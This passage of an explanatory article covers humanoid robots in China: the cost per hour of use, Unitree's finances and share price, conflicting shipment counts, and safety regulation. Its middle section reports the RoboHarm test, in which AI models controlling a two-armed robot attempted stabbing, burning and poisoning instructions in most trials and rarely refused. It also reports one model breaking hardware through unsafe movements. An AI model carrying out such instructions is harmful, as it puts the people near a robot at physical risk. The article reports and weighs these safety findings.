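Homes come last mainly because of the cost per hour of use rather than the robots' intelligence. In the earlier example, a shop robot that cost 100,000 yuan and lasted ten years would cost 2.3 yuan per working hour before maintenance. A household robot with the same price and lifespan that worked one hour a day would cost 27 yuan an hour, almost as much as the worker. Families may accept this for convenience, as they do with cars that stand idle most of the day. But for homes to overtake other markets, as Wang suggested on November 30 they might, robots would have to be much cheaper or have several hours of useful work to do every day.

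Deployments so far support Wang's original order, though they reflect customers' willingness to experiment more than the robots' profitability. Factories could still catch up quickly, because a manufacturer that finds one profitable job for a robot can often repeat it at many identical stations, while each shop has its own layout and slow hours.

### Harmful instructions and ordinary accidents

Robots that work among customers and families also have to refuse some instructions. On September 18, 2026, Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test in which three models controlled a real two-armed robot and received five hazardous instructions. Each model had 20 trials per instruction. 爱范儿's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attempted the harmful action in 97 percent of its trials and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in 80 percent. MolmoAct2, an open-source vision-language-action model with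 no mechanism for refusing, attempted it in every trial.

| Model | Attempted | Completed, of the trials it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 80% | 34% |
| MolmoAct2 | 100% | 6% |

Claude's apparent advantage over Astra depends on a single instruction. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the 300 trials produced only 22 explicit safety refusals, 20 of which came from one model refusing one task. Since Claude refused 20 times, it must have refused that instruction every time and attempted the other four every time. This doesn't show that Claude would refuse a fifth of all harmful requests, because a different set of five instructions might have produced a refusal rate of 0 or 60 percent.

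Robocurve concedes that 20 trials per task can distinguish behaviour that always occurs from behaviour that never occurs, but not most rates in between. No independent team has repeated the test. Some critics think it penalizes sensible behaviour. They point out that the robot handled props, and that a household robot couldn't cook dinner if it refused every action that resembled a harmful one. The objection is fair for some of the trials, but it doesn't explain why the models refused so rarely overall.

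The completion rates are perhaps more worrying than the refusal rates. MolmoAct2 did little damage because it was bad at the tasks, but a model good enough to pass the 80/80 test would presumably complete most of the harmful actions it attempted.

Popular AI argues that refusals are a weak safety barrier and that the machine needs its own limits. A cap on force, or a zone the arm cannot enter, works regardless of what the model decides or who gives the instruction. Such limits would prevent many collisions but not every misuse, since a robot can do harm with a gentle movement and an ordinary object.

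Harmless instructions can also lead to damage. 爱范儿 reports that in an early real-robot evaluation on RoboDojo, Astra made unsafe movements during normal tasks and broke hardware, and the researchers ended the planned tests early. In a shop, a robot moving like that could hit a customer. Cutting the power is the usual emergency response, but it makes a standing humanoid fall over. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization was drafting a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance.

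China has made progress mainly on technical standards and voluntary commitments. 中财网 reports that a national standard for the overall architecture of robots' intelligent control systems has taken effect. Its title suggests that it covers how the parts of a system fit together more than whether a robot is safe near a child. At the World Robot Conference in August, two Chinese-led robotics bodies and 268 institutions and companies issued an initiative for "positive and benevolent development", according to the Beijing government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes* (2026), but such an initiative does not stop anyone from selling a dangerous robot.

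Some researchers want much stricter rules. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, describes a paper that calls for immediate, independent safety certification of robots that run on language models, as in aviation or medicine. The researchers tested the models in everyday settings, such as helping in a kitchen or assisting an older person at home.

Certification of this kind would be hard to reconcile with how Wang expects robots to improve. Inspectors approve a particular design, but he expects the robots' AI models to change every month or two. Requiring a new approval for each model would delay improvements for customers, but without one the existing approval would soon be out of date. Regulators could instead certify the body and its limits on force and speed, and let the model change within those limits. This would favour manufacturers that control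 the robot's low-level software, including Unitree.

Liability is a similar problem. Suppose a robot with a Unitree body, an OpenAI model and software from a local installer drops a pan on someone's foot. The gripper may have slipped, the model may have misjudged the handle, or the installer may have set up the camera badly. A business can insure against such accidents only if an insurer can estimate how often they happen, which requires records from many robots over many hours.

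### Nineteen thousand or forty thousand humanoids

Xinhua cites industry data that put worldwide humanoid shipments at about 19,100 in the first half of 2026. According to the Beijing government and Reuters, a report released at the World Robot Conference counted more than 40,000 from China alone. Both counts put China's share of the market at about 97 percent, so the lower one implies about 18,500 Chinese humanoids, less than half the higher count.

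The two counts most likely differ because they define a humanoid differently. Jiemian's *Unitree says 2025 humanoid robot shipments topped 5,500, beating forecasts* notes that Unitree's figure covers only "pure" humanoids and leaves out wheeled and dual-arm machines. A broad definition would include North and Galbot's wheeled robots. If wheeled and similar machines account for the whole gap, China shipped more of them than of walking humanoids, which is plausible because shops and warehouses have flat floors. Small educational robots, or robots still in distributors' warehouses, could also explain part of the gap.

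An older figure in Xinhua's report also suggests that definitions vary. By that count, China shipped 14,400 humanoids a year, or 80 percent of the world total, which leaves 3,600 a year for the rest of the world. In the newer figures, the rest of the world has 3 percent of 19,100, or fewer than 600 in six months. Foreign makers have probably not lost two-thirds of their sales, so a growth rate calculated from these figures would partly reflect a change in how people count.

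Even a single company's sales count can be uncertain. The research firm Omdia estimated Unitree's 2025 humanoid shipments at about 4,200, and Unitree later reported over 5,500. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) cites the prospectus's figure of 5,632 humanoids sold from 2023 to 2025. Subtracting Unitree's reported 2025 shipments from that total leaves at most 132 for 2023 and 2024 combined. Yet humanoids brought in 118 million yuan in 2024, about 30 percent of the company's revenue, which would be roughly 900,000 yuan per robot. Unitree probably counts shipments and completed sales at different times.

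Unitree expected to ship 10,000 to 20,000 humanoids in 2026. It has since lost its lead to its Chinese rival AgiBot, which shipped more in the first half of the year, according to the research firms IDC and SAG (胡, 2026, *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%*).

Neither count shows how many of these robots do paid work. Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026) says that robots are used mainly for commercial shows and research and are not yet used in production on a large scale. This fits Unitree's customer list, which consists mostly of universities and research institutes. Some future shipments will also go to free trials, under a programme launched at the conference that will select 1,000 uses for robots a year.

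Laboratories that buy humanoids to experiment on and theatres that buy them to dance are real customers, but their demand has a different limit from demand for labour. A university may need ten robots. A warehouse may need a thousand, but it will buy them only if their work covers their cost.

### Unitree's sales and its first months as a listed company

Unitree has shown that a company can make money from robots before they do much useful work. Its revenue more than quadrupled in 2025, and over 40 percent of its sales came from abroad.

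| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Change from a year earlier | Net profit (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 393 | +147% | |
| 2025 | 1,700 | +333% | 278 |
| First half of 2026 | about 1,150 | +49% | 274 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 665 | +70% | 113 |

Unitree's 2025 profit understates its performance because the company booked a large one-off cost for staff shares. Without exceptional items, it earned 591 million yuan. Growth has since slowed considerably, although the third quarter was better than the first half.

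Unitree's third-quarter profit fell by 17 percent from a year earlier because the company spent much more on research, mainly on models for robots and the computing power to train them. Research spending rose by 250 percent, or about 91 million yuan, to 127 million. Pre-tax profit fell by only 43 million, so Unitree could have reported higher profits without the extra research spending. Selling costs for the first nine months also tripled, to 230 million.

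The share price has depended much more on expectations than on these results. Unitree sold its shares at 150.80 yuan each and listed in Shanghai on August 19. The stock opened at 1,100 yuan and closed about 460 percent above the offer price, then fell 19 percent the next day. In October it gained more than 65 percent in seven trading days, and the company issued a risk warning.

Unitree's shares stood at 666 yuan on October 29, after its quarterly results, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026). With about 404 million shares, the company was worth about 269 billion yuan, or 158 times its 2025 revenue. Investors who pay that price expect a mass market, which universities and dance shows are unlikely to provide.

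Politics could also close part of that market. RTHK's *Unitree boss says 'ChatGPT moment' closer for industry* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission banned future imports of foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots, citing national security. The ban wouldn't affect all of Unitree's foreign sales, but improvements in GPT-7 wouldn't lift it.

### Investors after Astra

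GPT-6 Astra unsettled investors in companies that train models for robots. Investors had valued these companies on the assumption that general-purpose models could not easily take over robot control, an industry insider told 虎嗅. Funding for the field fell in September, and investors began to ask whether a start-up's product might soon be replaceable. The start-ups also face much richer rivals. ByteDance has advertised dozens of robotics jobs, and DeepSeek has reportedly led an investment in Winverse AI, a company founded by a former Tencent scientist.

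The fall had other causes besides Astra. Chinese regulators had become stricter about humanoid companies seeking to list, and investors were already cautious because sales had not kept up with valuations. Sharpa announced its 4.5 billion yuan round only days before OpenAI released Astra, so one month's figures may partly reflect the timing of large deals. According to 虎嗅, Astra has not changed what robots do on production lines.

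Hardware makers and data suppliers look better placed. If a general-purpose model can control many different robots, the price of control software should fall, making more robot hardware worth buying. Nvidia, for example, adopted Unitree's H2 Plus in June 2026 as the reference humanoid for its own robot models, though 钛媒体 points out that the hands came from Sharpa. Unitree also makes several hundred thousand joint motors and modules a year, which it can sell to other robot makers.

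But Unitree could lose this advantage if every manufacturer can use the same brain, because customers will then compare bodies mainly on price and durability. 胡 reports that the prices of some humanoids are already falling as the supply chain grows. At lower prices, Unitree would sell more robots but could earn less on each.

The company also plans to spend heavily on the part of the business that Wang expects outsiders to transform. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026) reports that 2.022 billion yuan, nearly half of its planned spending from the share sale, will go to research on robot models, compared with 1.11 billion for robot bodies. If GPT-7 does what Wang hopes, some of that research will be unnecessary. Unitree would still need software to fit an outside model to its robots' joints and sensors, and it would need its own model if OpenAI raised its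 prices or the US government restricted Chinese access. The spending is therefore reasonable insurance, though expensive for a company that earned 113 million yuan last quarter.
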